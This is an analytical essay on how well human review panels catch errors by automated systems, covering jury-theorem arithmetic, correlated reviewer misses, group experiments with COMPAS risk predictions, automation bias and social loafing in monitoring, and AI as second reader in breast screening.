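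A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of correct decisions is right in 895 cases out of 1,000, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from agreeing with software that was already right. Although such a reviewer seems to fit Condorcet's idea of a competent juror, a later form of the theorem, which the encyclopedia also describes, is stricter. It requires a juror to do better than chance both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Applied to a review panel, this means each member must catch more than half of the wrong outputs.

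The reversal comes from majority voting, not from adding reviewers. If two reviewers each independently catch 40 per cent of errors and either can overturn a decision, together they catch 64 per cent, but they also overturn more correct decisions.

Unequal skill causes a similar difficulty. If an expert who catches 80 per cent of errors sits on a panel with two colleagues who catch 60 per cent each, the majority catches only about 74 per cent, because the colleagues sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right. The panel may still be worth having because it wrongly overturns far fewer correct decisions than the expert would alone.

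Members may also try less hard when they know that others are checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury models usually treat each person's competence as fixed, whatever the size of the group. In the example, if each reviewer's catch rate fell from 60 to about 37 per cent, two reviewers who could each overturn a decision would catch no more errors than one working at the original rate, and the second salary would be wasted.

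### When reviewers miss the same errors

The calculations so far assume that reviewers' errors are independent, which is their least realistic assumption. Reviewers who vote in secret and never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because of shared influences, such as a misleading file or a training course.

Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' misses, where 0 means that the misses are independent and 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same errors. Each reviewer misses 40 per cent of errors, so the probability that both miss a given one is

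0.4 × 0.4 + r × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24r.

When the correlation between two reviewers' misses is r = 0.5, the chance that both miss an error is 0.28. If either can overturn a decision, they therefore catch 72 per cent of errors, compared with 84 per cent if their misses were independent. At r = 1 they catch 60 per cent, the same as one reviewer alone. If their wrongful overturns also have a correlation of 0.5, the pair reverses about 66 correct decisions instead of 88, because more of their mistakes fall on the same decisions.

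*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) links this correlation to a simple model of influence, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of that probability. Voters who copy half the time have a correlation of 0.25, and they would have to copy about 71 per cent of the time to reach 0.5.

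A machine's recommendation only loosely resembles an opinion leader. In the cases where the output is wrong, the machine is by definition less accurate than the reviewers. The recommendation also makes reviewers' misses correlated only because some wrong outputs are more convincing than others. If all wrong outputs were equally convincing, they would lower each reviewer's catch rate without making reviewers miss the same cases.

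Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors come with a high confidence score and plausible supporting evidence, and each reviewer catches only 25 per cent of them. The other 50 contain an obvious flaw, and each reviewer catches 95 per cent. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent overall, and the two never confer. But about 28 of the convincing errors get past both reviewers, so together they catch about 72 of the 100 errors, the same as when r is 0.5.

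Majority voting does worse here. A panel of three catches 57 errors, fewer than one reviewer alone, and the number falls towards 50 as the panel grows. A very large panel would catch all the obvious errors but miss all the convincing ones, because adding reviewers doesn't help when the evidence misleads most of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises a similar concern about forecasters who consult the same few language models. The models make forecasters' errors alike only if the models share biases, so that switching models doesn't help, and the forecasters absorb those biases. A reviewer who ignores the system's recommendation therefore can't inherit its mistakes.

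Hiding the recommendation doesn't make reviewers independent either, since some cases are hard for everybody. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, when the machine was wrong and one person had judged the case correctly without seeing its answer, a second person who hadn't seen it either was correct only 47 per cent of the time. People who had seen the wrong advice and disagreed with it kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of such cases. Keeping a correct answer is easier than reaching one afresh, so the two rates measure different things, but the 47 per cent rate is a reason not to assume that reviewers who work separately will make separate errors.

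An organisation can check whether reviewers' errors are correlated by counting how often the reviewers disagree. In the example, independent reviewers would disagree on 48 of the 100 errors, but on only 24 at r = 0.5. Sasahara and colleagues recommend comparing the rate at which a panel splits with the rate expected under independence, after allowing for easy cases and unequal skill. They calculate that twenty independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, would have at least two dissenters in about 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority would almost never be wrong. Good panels should therefore disagree fairly often. A panel that rarely does may have very easy cases, or members who all rely on the same thing.

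### A test with lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of dependence reduces a committee's accuracy. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees with no experience of radiological diagnosis attended a short course and then classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the right answers. The trainees worked alone, and the researchers afterwards grouped their answers into every possible committee of three within each group. They compared each committee's majority answer with what the same three people would have achieved if their errors had been independent.

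The control group judged the scans without AI help, and its members were right 67.8 per cent of the time on average. Majority voting raised that to 70.5 per cent, compared with the 75.6 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. The committees therefore got about a third of the improvement predicted by Condorcet's theorem. The shortfall could not have come from discussion or machine recommendations, but it may have come from the trainees having attended the same lecture or from the researchers' deliberate choice of ten hard scans.

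Other trainees saw an AI system's estimate of the chance of cancer, either during the training workshop, while making their diagnoses or both.

| When AI helped | One trainee | Majority of three | Expected if independent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

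The gap shrank by more than half when everyone saw the same AI estimates during diagnosis, although it should have widened if shared advice makes people's errors more alike. It widened slightly when people had AI help only during training, perhaps because that help taught everyone to look for the same features.

One likely reason is that the trainees didn't adopt the machine's mistakes. It misclassified 5 of the 30 scans, and trainees who had its help only during diagnosis rejected its wrong answers two thirds of the time. It also seems to have corrected the unaided trainees' shared mistake of seeing cancer in harmless nodules. Committees without AI raised a false alarm on 41.5 per cent of benign scans, compared with 13.2 per cent for committees with AI during diagnosis. But the committees with AI during diagnosis missed slightly more cancers, 21.6 per cent against 17.5 per cent.

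The result is evidence against any general claim that a shared recommendation must make a panel's errors more alike. It is weaker evidence about how many of a machine's errors a panel will catch, because only five scans tested that and the gap was calculated across those five and the other 25 together. The trainees could also win a cash prize and were warned that the AI could be wrong. Officials with a long queue of cases might defer to it more, and then the convincing errors would matter as they did in the calculation above.

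### Choosing people with different blind spots

If similar people miss similar errors, a panel can catch more by including people who miss different ones. Suppose that half of a benefits system's 100 errors are medical and half concern how a claimant manages at home. A doctor catches 95 per cent of the medical errors and 25 per cent of the domestic ones, and a member with experience of disability does the reverse. Each catches 60 per cent overall, like every reviewer in the original example. If either can overturn a decision, they catch 96 errors between them, compared with 84 for an independent pair and 72 for the pair with the same blind spot.

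If both must agree, however, the mixed pair catches only 24 errors, fewer than the 36 for an independent pair, because the doctor blocks corrections of errors that only the other member can see, and vice versa. An agency that recruits people for their different knowledge but requires unanimity to overturn a decision will waste most of that knowledge.

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) is the best-known mathematical case for diversity. In its model, people take turns searching for the best solution to a problem, each improving the current solution until their own method gets stuck. Hong and Page assume that nobody always finds the best solution alone, but that wherever one person gets stuck, somebody else in the population can make progress. If the pool of candidates is very large, the top performers will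 all be copies of the single best searcher and will get stuck in the same places. A random group of the same size, if it is big enough, will do better because it will contain somebody who can help at each of those places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that a large enough random group reaches the best solution and that copies of one imperfect person sometimes don't. She also showed that the theorem as originally stated needed a further assumption to be true, and she thought that the simulations published with it showed, at most, a benefit of randomness.

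Daniel Singer (2019) defended Hong and Page on this last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. He argued that the random groups succeed because they contain a variety of methods, and that random selection is only one way to get that variety. But the same year Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page's simulated problems were so irregular that skill at one carried over poorly to the next. On more orderly problems, where expertise does carry over, groups of the best performers could outperform random groups.

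Thompson seems right that the theorem can't establish that a diverse panel of real people will beat a panel of experts. The mechanism still holds, and the calculation with the doctor shows it more simply. The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once they see it. That assumption fits some reviews well. Any officer could have checked whether Alvi Choudhury had been in meetings in Southampton, once a colleague had thought to ask. It fits much less well when reviewers must judge whether two blurred photographs show the same man, because the person who is right has no way to prove it to the others.

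### Knowledge that only one member has

A member's special knowledge is also of little use if the others never hear it. Discussion ought to solve this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who deliberate can share their sources, which makes their votes less independent but usually better informed. Ideally, everyone ends up knowing everything that anyone knew at the start.

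Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found that real groups fall well short of this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, they had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president, with no machine involved. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every student had read all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. When each student saw only part of the best candidate's case, no more than about a quarter of groups did, although the four students together still had all the facts.

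Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. The students also arrived with a preference based on the facts they had read, and a group that already agrees on the wrong candidate has little reason to look for more facts.

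Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups whose members held different pieces of the answer were eight times less likely to reach it than groups whose members all had full information.

This is a problem for mixed panels because members are often appointed for knowing something the others don't. A lone community representative who knows how a form confuses applicants, or a lone specialist who knows that a drug distorts a test result, is like the student with the missing fact. The chair could ask that member to report what they know before anyone states a view, so that sharing it would at least not depend on a 30 per cent chance.

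## Laboratory experiments with groups reviewing machine advice

In the hidden-profile experiments, groups had to work out an answer for themselves. A review panel usually starts with an answer from software, and its members can accept it without sharing anything they know. Few experiments have compared how groups and individuals handle a machine's answer. The one closest to a review panel's work is an American experiment on predicting crime, in which the machine's output was about a person. In the others, people in simulated cockpits and chemical plants supervised a machine that monitored equipment.

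### Groups judging who will reoffend

For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, each giving eight facts such as age, race, criminal record and current charge. They saw whether COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in several US states, predicted that the defendant would reoffend within two years, and then made their own prediction. The researchers could check every answer against records of who did reoffend.

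Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in an online chatroom until every member chose the same answer. The researchers wanted groups of three, but some people dropped out or went idle, leaving 49 trios and 43 pairs. Everyone first practised on eight cases with feedback, so they had seen COMPAS get three of the eight wrong. They then answered six more cases, with a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer.

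Groups were right 57.8 per cent of the time and individuals 55.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. They differed more in how often they agreed with COMPAS, which was 73 per cent of cases for groups and 60 per cent for individuals. Groups rejected 32 per cent of COMPAS's wrong outputs (the catch rate), against 47 per cent for individuals. But they also rejected fewer of its correct outputs (the wrongful overturn rate), at 24 per cent against 37 per cent.

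The two effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was wrong so often. It was correct on 56.7 per cent of the 30 profiles from which the researchers drew their cases, so someone who accepted every output would have done about as well as the individuals or the groups.

A pilot study helps show whether people followed COMPAS or merely happened to agree with it. Other participants judged the same 30 profiles without seeing its predictions. They were right 47.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and agreed with COMPAS in only 42.3 per cent of cases. These figures imply that they were right on roughly 56 per cent of the profiles that COMPAS got wrong, compared with 47 per cent for individuals who saw its predictions and 32 per cent for groups who did. Seeing the advice therefore seems to have led people away from some correct judgements. It also led them away from many wrong ones,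 since the unaided participants contradicted about 59 per cent of COMPAS's correct predictions.

### What a simple vote would have caught

By a rough calculation that Chiang and colleagues did not make, if three people each catch 47 per cent of COMPAS's errors, never confer and make independent mistakes, their majority vote catches about 46 per cent. The groups caught only 32 per cent, so at first sight discussion made them miss almost a third of the errors that a vote would have caught.

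But nearly half of the groups were pairs, and a pair that disagrees has no majority. If pairs overturned an output only when both members rejected it, they would catch 0.47 × 0.47, or 22 per cent, of the errors. Combining 43 such pairs with 49 trios that vote by majority gives a catch rate of 35 per cent and a wrongful overturn rate of 23 per cent, close to the real groups' rates.

| | Individuals | Groups | Three independent votes (calculated) | Same mix of pairs and trios, output stands in a tie (calculated) |
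|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 47% | 32% | 46% | 35% |
| Wrongful overturn rate | 37% | 24% | 31% | 23% |
| Same answer as COMPAS | 60% | 73% | 63% | 72% |
| Correct at the end | 55% | 58% | 59% | 59% |

Discussion itself may therefore have done little harm, and most of the extra over-reliance could have come from how groups settled their disagreements. The match is limited evidence for this, because each measured catch rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points and the members' mistakes can't have been fully independent when they had all read the same file.

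### Opening position and tiebreaker

The chat logs make this explanation more plausible. Some groups that could not agree let COMPAS decide. In one, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, another thought he wouldn't, and a third proposed, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The first member, who had been unsure from the start, went along with the others. The experiment's rules required the group to reach a consensus before moving on to the next case and gave it no other way out of a deadlock.

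Every chat opened with an automatic message stating COMPAS's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. One person's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." The conversation could then easily turn to whether COMPAS was right, with members looking for facts in the profile that supported or refuted its prediction. In other groups, people formed a view of the defendant first, then cited COMPAS in support or reposted its prediction to remind everyone of it. Some groups never mentioned COMPAS.

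Chiang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one reason the groups relied more on the machine. But the individuals also saw the prediction at the start, so anchoring explains the difference only if discussion strengthened it, and the experiment can't show whether it did. Another possible reason is pressure to agree. If one member keeps bringing up the machine's answer, the others may see that member as defending it and give in so that the group can finish.

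Another group overturned the machine's prediction. One member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second disagreed with the machine because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two immediately agreed with the second member, who had pointed to something everybody could check in the profile. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the machine's answer when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody has a strong opinion against it.

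The confidence ratings fit this account. When groups correctly overturned COMPAS, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. Individuals were generally less confident when they went against the machine, but group members were not.

Objections seem to survive discussion better when they come with a reason others can check than when they are vague doubts. If the panel's rules let the software's answer stand in a deadlock, a member who doubts it has to persuade everyone else. A panel could instead send deadlocks to another reviewer, or take no action against the person affected until someone finds better evidence.

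### Race and differences of outlook

COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In the experiment's 30 profiles, it did so for 44.4 per cent of the Black defendants who had not reoffended and 11.1 per cent of the white defendants who had not. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but the racial gap in their overall accuracy was smaller. Individuals were right about 48.4 per cent of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups were right about 56.9 per cent of Black defendants and 58.7 per cent of white ones, a gap of 1.8 points.

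Most of that improvement came from better judgements about Black defendants, but some of it came from groups doing slightly worse than individuals on white defendants. The result is also tentative, because Chiang and colleagues compared groups and individuals on seven measures of fairness and only this one showed a statistically significant difference. Both groups and individuals predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, by similar margins (8.3 and 8.9 percentage points), although the researchers had made sure that both sets of defendants reoffended equally often. On this evidence, a panel might make accuracy more equal across demographic groups, but it can't be relied on to correct a biased tool.

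The researchers also looked at whether groups with more varied members behaved differently. Before the main experiment, every participant judged eight profiles that differed in the defendant's race and whether the charge was a felony or a lesser offence. The researchers used these answers to work out how far each person treated race and the seriousness of the charge as signs of risk. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in different directions on this measure.

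The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with COMPAS in 60 per cent of cases, the same as people working alone, whereas the other 79 groups agreed with it in 75 per cent. But the diverse groups were no more accurate. Each group saw two defendants whose profiles were identical except for race. The diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about the same.

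Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison, and the definition of high diversity is another reason for caution. A trio qualified only if all three pairings of its members leaned in different directions, whereas a pair needed only one such difference. Most of the 13 highly diverse groups were therefore probably pairs, which fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation, under which pairs should follow the machine more than trios do. Perhaps people with opposed views of what makes a defendant risky argue for longer before they give in, but 13 groups are too few to tell. The measure also captured differences in opinion about race and charges, which have little to do with the differences in knowledge that might lead an organisation to put a doctor and a disabled person on the same panel.

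### From online workers to trained panels

The participants in this experiment were untrained and bad at the task, which considerably limits how far its findings apply. A majority vote would help trained staff who caught 70 per cent of a system's errors, but would slightly hurt Chiang's participants, who caught fewer than half. Better reviewers might also hold firmer opinions and leave fewer deadlocks for the machine to settle.

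Members of these groups also had no separate information to share, because they all read the same eight facts and could look up nothing else. In practice, a child protection team can ring the family's doctor, and an officer can check a suspect's alibi. An experiment with a fixed profile can measure how people weigh evidence together, but not how they find new evidence, which may be the most useful thing a panel does.

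The participants were anonymous strangers who decided six cases together in a chatroom and never met again. Colleagues who sit on a panel for years can learn whose doubts are worth listening to. They can also learn to avoid contradicting the senior member, or to accept the software's advice because it is nearly always right and the queue is long. Six cases are too few for these habits to form, so the experiment can't show whether a trained panel would rely on its software more or less than these groups did. The participants also had little reason to care about the defendants, whose cases had ended years earlier.

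One finding suggests that working in a group may affect people's sense of responsibility. At the end, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. For correct decisions, group members gave COMPAS more credit and themselves less than individuals did, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of people sharing it. For wrong decisions, there was no clear difference. Group members might also put in less effort when they feel less responsible, and several experiments on monitoring machines have tested this directly.

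### A second person watching the same machine

Aviation and heavy industry usually add a second person to catch what automation misses. The operators in these experiments, like reviewers, must keep checking an aid that is usually right, although the machine makes no decisions about people.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments in which psychology students at the University of Illinois at Chicago flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always correct.

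In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aided students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aided students had largely stopped looking for events themselves. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.4 on average, while the others missed 0.2.

The second experiment compared 48 students who flew alone with 96 who flew in pairs, one as pilot and one as co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. Over four flights, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across all conditions, participants on average overlooked 1.85 of the missed events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Skitka found no reliable difference between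 pairs and individuals on either count, and the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), describes them as equally prone to both kinds of error.

The null result seems unlikely to be due only to a small sample. If the two crew members had watched independently and either could raise the alarm, the number of overlooked events should have fallen from about 1.9 to about 0.6. An experiment with 96 crews would probably have detected a drop of that size, though it could have missed a smaller benefit.

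The same experiment also tested training and reminders to verify. Students whose instructions explained automation bias and its two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those who had only the ordinary training. Explaining the bias reduced these commission errors more than adding a second person did. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had a clear effect. None of these measures helped students notice events that the aid had missed.

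Skitka's colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional two-pilot crews and found that automation bias persisted. Two trained people can both miss a problem that their automation fails to detect, even in a job where checking instruments is routine. The study can't show whether the second pilot helped, because no pilots flew alone.

### Why the second person may not help

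Skitka counted errors but did not record how often each crew member looked at the instruments, so her results don't show whether people checked less or looked and missed the same things. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how often people checked in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. In their Berlin experiment, 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure.

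Half of the participants believed that they alone were responsible for this task. The others met a partner, who sat behind a partition, and were told that they would both monitor the same system and that only the team's performance would count, but their computers were not linked. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured only how often people checked.

People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with about 85 for those who thought they had a partner. The gap widened over the session, with people working alone checking slightly more and the others slightly less. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for this drop in effort when people believe they are sharing a task.

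The researchers then counted the diagnoses that at least one partner had checked, which came to 125. Two people would have covered about 137 if each had worked as hard as people did alone and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because 125 was not significantly more than the 112 checked by people working alone. But their figures are just as consistent with loafing having removed about half of the benefit, and with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. The trend over time supports their more pessimistic reading, because the pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes and had mostly gone after that.

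*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) offers better evidence, because its automation sometimes failed and it tested a remedy. It reports two experiments in which people monitored a machine alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner learned that only the team's result would matter. Individually, they found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Others with a partner expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures.

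In the earlier calculation, a second reviewer no longer helped once each person's catch rate had fallen by more than a third. A fall of a quarter cancels the gain only if a person working alone would have found at least about 89 per cent of the failures, or if the two reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Loafing and shared blind spots can therefore combine to cancel the gain from a second reviewer, and an organisation that fixes one may still have the other.

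Members of larger panels have more people to rely on. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, a researcher on nuclear security, which assumes that each additional person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but bigger crews would eventually do worse.

The remedy in the 2018 experiments is fairly simple to apply, since participants only had to expect that somebody would look at their individual results. An organisation could get the same effect by recording each reviewer's judgement separately and checking it on cases with known answers, such as the planted errors that the EDPS recommends. This is impossible when a committee records only a joint decision, because nobody can tell afterwards who spotted the problem. The experiments were too short to show whether reviewers would keep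 up the effort after months of uneventful feedback.

### Keeping people apart from the machine

Individual feedback addresses how much effort people make, but they still read the machine's answer before forming their own. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which neither the first person nor the one who settles disagreements sees the machine's answer. The procedure raised overall accuracy but caught fewer of the machine's errors.

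The gain came from disagreements in which the machine was right. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own judgement adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. A second person who did not know the machine's answer reached the same answer in 71 per cent of such cases. People seem to defend a judgement they have already made, and the second person had none to defend. Chiang's groups had the opposite problem. They saw COMPAS's answer at the start, so they had less of a judgement of their own to defend.

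One of the ten datasets used almost the same task as Chiang and colleagues, with laypeople predicting whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. The separate procedure performed better in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It also outperformed advice with an explanation by 3 points among dermatologists judging skin lesions.

It depends heavily on the people being good at the task, however. If a person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, Berger and colleagues give the procedure's accuracy as

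*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*mp*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. Substituting *p* = 0.475 for Chiang's unaided participants and *m* = 0.567 for COMPAS gives about 51 per cent, which is worse than the 57.8 per cent that the groups achieved by discussing cases with the machine's prediction in view. Similarly, in Berger and colleagues' study of fake hotel reviews, which people could detect only 51 per cent of the time, the procedure did worse than some forms of explained advice.

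Results also depended on who broke the tie when a person disagreed with the machine. The researchers sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The weakest third gained 17 percentage points over ordinary advice when a member of the strongest third was the tiebreaker, and even the strongest third gained 5.6 points from a tiebreaker as good as themselves. With a weak tiebreaker, everyone did slightly worse than with ordinary advice. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, so an organisation could reserve its most experienced reviewers for that role and still spare them at least half of the caseload.

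All of these results come from recombining the answers of people who had worked alone. They didn't know that a colleague might settle the case, so they weren't tempted to loaf as participants in the Berlin experiments were. In a working office, the first reviewer would know that a disagreement with the machine goes to somebody else, and might examine the file less carefully. The second reviewer would know that every case they received was disputed, even without seeing who had said what. Mixing in some undisputed cases, much as the Dutch regulator suggests for flagged ones, would hide which cases were disputed but take more of the experienced reviewers' time.

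## Breast screening, where missed errors can be counted

Breast screening already sends disputed cases to a further reviewer, although until recently the first two reviewers were both people. In the UK programme, two readers (doctors or specially trained radiographers) each examine a woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate recalls that both readers support.

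If the readers recall a woman, further tests show whether she has cancer. If they miss a cancer, it is usually found later. Doctors call it an interval cancer if it is found between a normal result and the next screening, for example because she notices a lump. Other missed cancers are found at the next screening, which in the UK is three years later. Researchers can then check the earlier decisions to see whether anyone had wanted to recall her. By contrast, police officers who reject a face match rarely learn whether the match was correct.

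Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall. Both describe the final decision, whoever made it. The catch rate and the wrongful overturn rate describe how reviewers respond to a machine's output. The machine can err by missing a cancer or by recalling a woman without cancer.

A cancer that appears three years after a normal result may have been missed, or it may have been invisible or absent at the time. Breast screening still has better evidence than any other field on how many errors a second person catches.

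### What a second reader adds

In most of the older research, two people read the same images and no machine was involved. The main meta-analysis, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, combined 17 studies that compared double with single reading. A second reader increased the number of cancers found and women recalled. But Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, report that recalls fell if the programme arbitrated disagreements. An older review, *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of double reading*, also concluded that consensus or arbitration finds more cancers with fewer recalls.

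Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* describes a British study of 805,206 women at 33 centres that suggests how much difference double reading makes. The figures in AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* imply that for every 10,000 women, the first reader's decisions alone would have led to 476 recalls and found 80 cancers. Double reading with arbitration led to 408 recalls and found 88 cancers. But the first readers knew that a colleague would also look, and they might have read differently if they had been the only check.

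*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screens. The second radiologist's recalls added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, but also 530 false alarms. The earlier calculations gave the same trade-off for two reviewers who can each overturn a decision. Arbitration then removes many of the false alarms, ideally while keeping most of the cancers.

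The choice of second reader also matters. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared the 28 possible pairings of eight radiologists. Double reading with consensus raised average sensitivity from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent by finding 37 more cancers. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of those. In one further case, the first reader had suspected a cancer, but it was dismissed in the consensus discussion.

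Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. In the British study, those that only the second reader found were smaller on average, and those still confined to the milk ducts were more often low-grade. But an audit in Swindon, one of several in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), looked at 132 patients whose cancer only one reader had spotted and found that three quarters of the cancers were invasive. Of the invasive cancers, 28 per cent were of the most aggressive grade.

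It is less clear whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which covers more than 1.1 million women, compared second readers who could see it with others who couldn't. The final recall rate was 3.96 per cent when the second reader was blinded and 4.16 per cent otherwise. But first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded. Blinding can't have caused that directly, so centres that blind their second readers probably differ in other ways too.

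Programmes have tried replacing the second reader with software before. A 2012 review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found only one study of adequate quality, a British trial with 28,204 women. One reader with a computer aid found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the reader with the aid recalled more women. The two approaches agreed on only 170 of 227 cancers. Replacing a person with a machine can therefore leave the number of missed cancers about the same while changing which women's cancers are missed.

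### Replacing the second reader with AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when people arbitrate between a person and a modern AI system. They started with mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, mostly taken in 2016. They excluded some women, mainly because the AI couldn't process their images, which left 45,602. Of these, 723 developed cancer within 39 months.

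The study compared two arms. In the human arm, the researchers kept both readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the output of a system built by Google, where several of the study's authors work. The system decided whether to recall each woman and drew boxes around suspicious areas.

The researchers then applied each centre's own rule for arbitration, which produced 8,732 cases across both arms. Twenty-two readers with an average of 13.5 years' experience judged these cases in pairs, agreeing on one decision for each. Each pair looked at the woman's current images and any from her previous screening before seeing the earlier opinions, which in the AI arm were the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes. The women's care had ended years before, so the pairs' decisions could not affect it.

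| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
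| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the "before" columns, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. Sensitivity looks low throughout because the original programme had missed more than half of the 723 cancers.

Before arbitration, the person and the AI together flagged about 70 more cancers than the two people did, but also raised about 1,400 more false alarms. All the additional cancers were ones that the programme had originally missed. The pairs then reviewed the disputed cases. In the AI arm, they removed about 3,900 false alarms and 117 cancers, or roughly 33 false alarms for each cancer. Of the 124 interval and next-round cancers that the person or the AI had flagged, only 31 were still recalled after arbitration.

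After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human arm's, a difference that could be due to chance. This met the study's requirement that the AI arm be no more than 5 points worse. But replacing the second reader no longer helped find cancers earlier.

The human arm shows that a second panel of experienced people can reverse a correct decision by the first. The original programme had recalled all 352 cancers in the table's first row. The study's pairs saw the same images and a copy of the original readers' opinions, but did not recall 26 of the cancers. Part of the reason may be that the copied paperwork sometimes lacked the location of the suspected cancer.

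Using the AI halved the number of first readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised the number of arbitrations by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. The rise was 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22 per cent at the one that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40 per cent if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but on that assumption their published counts suggest a saving nearer to a third. Either way, arbitration by the group became a larger part of the work.

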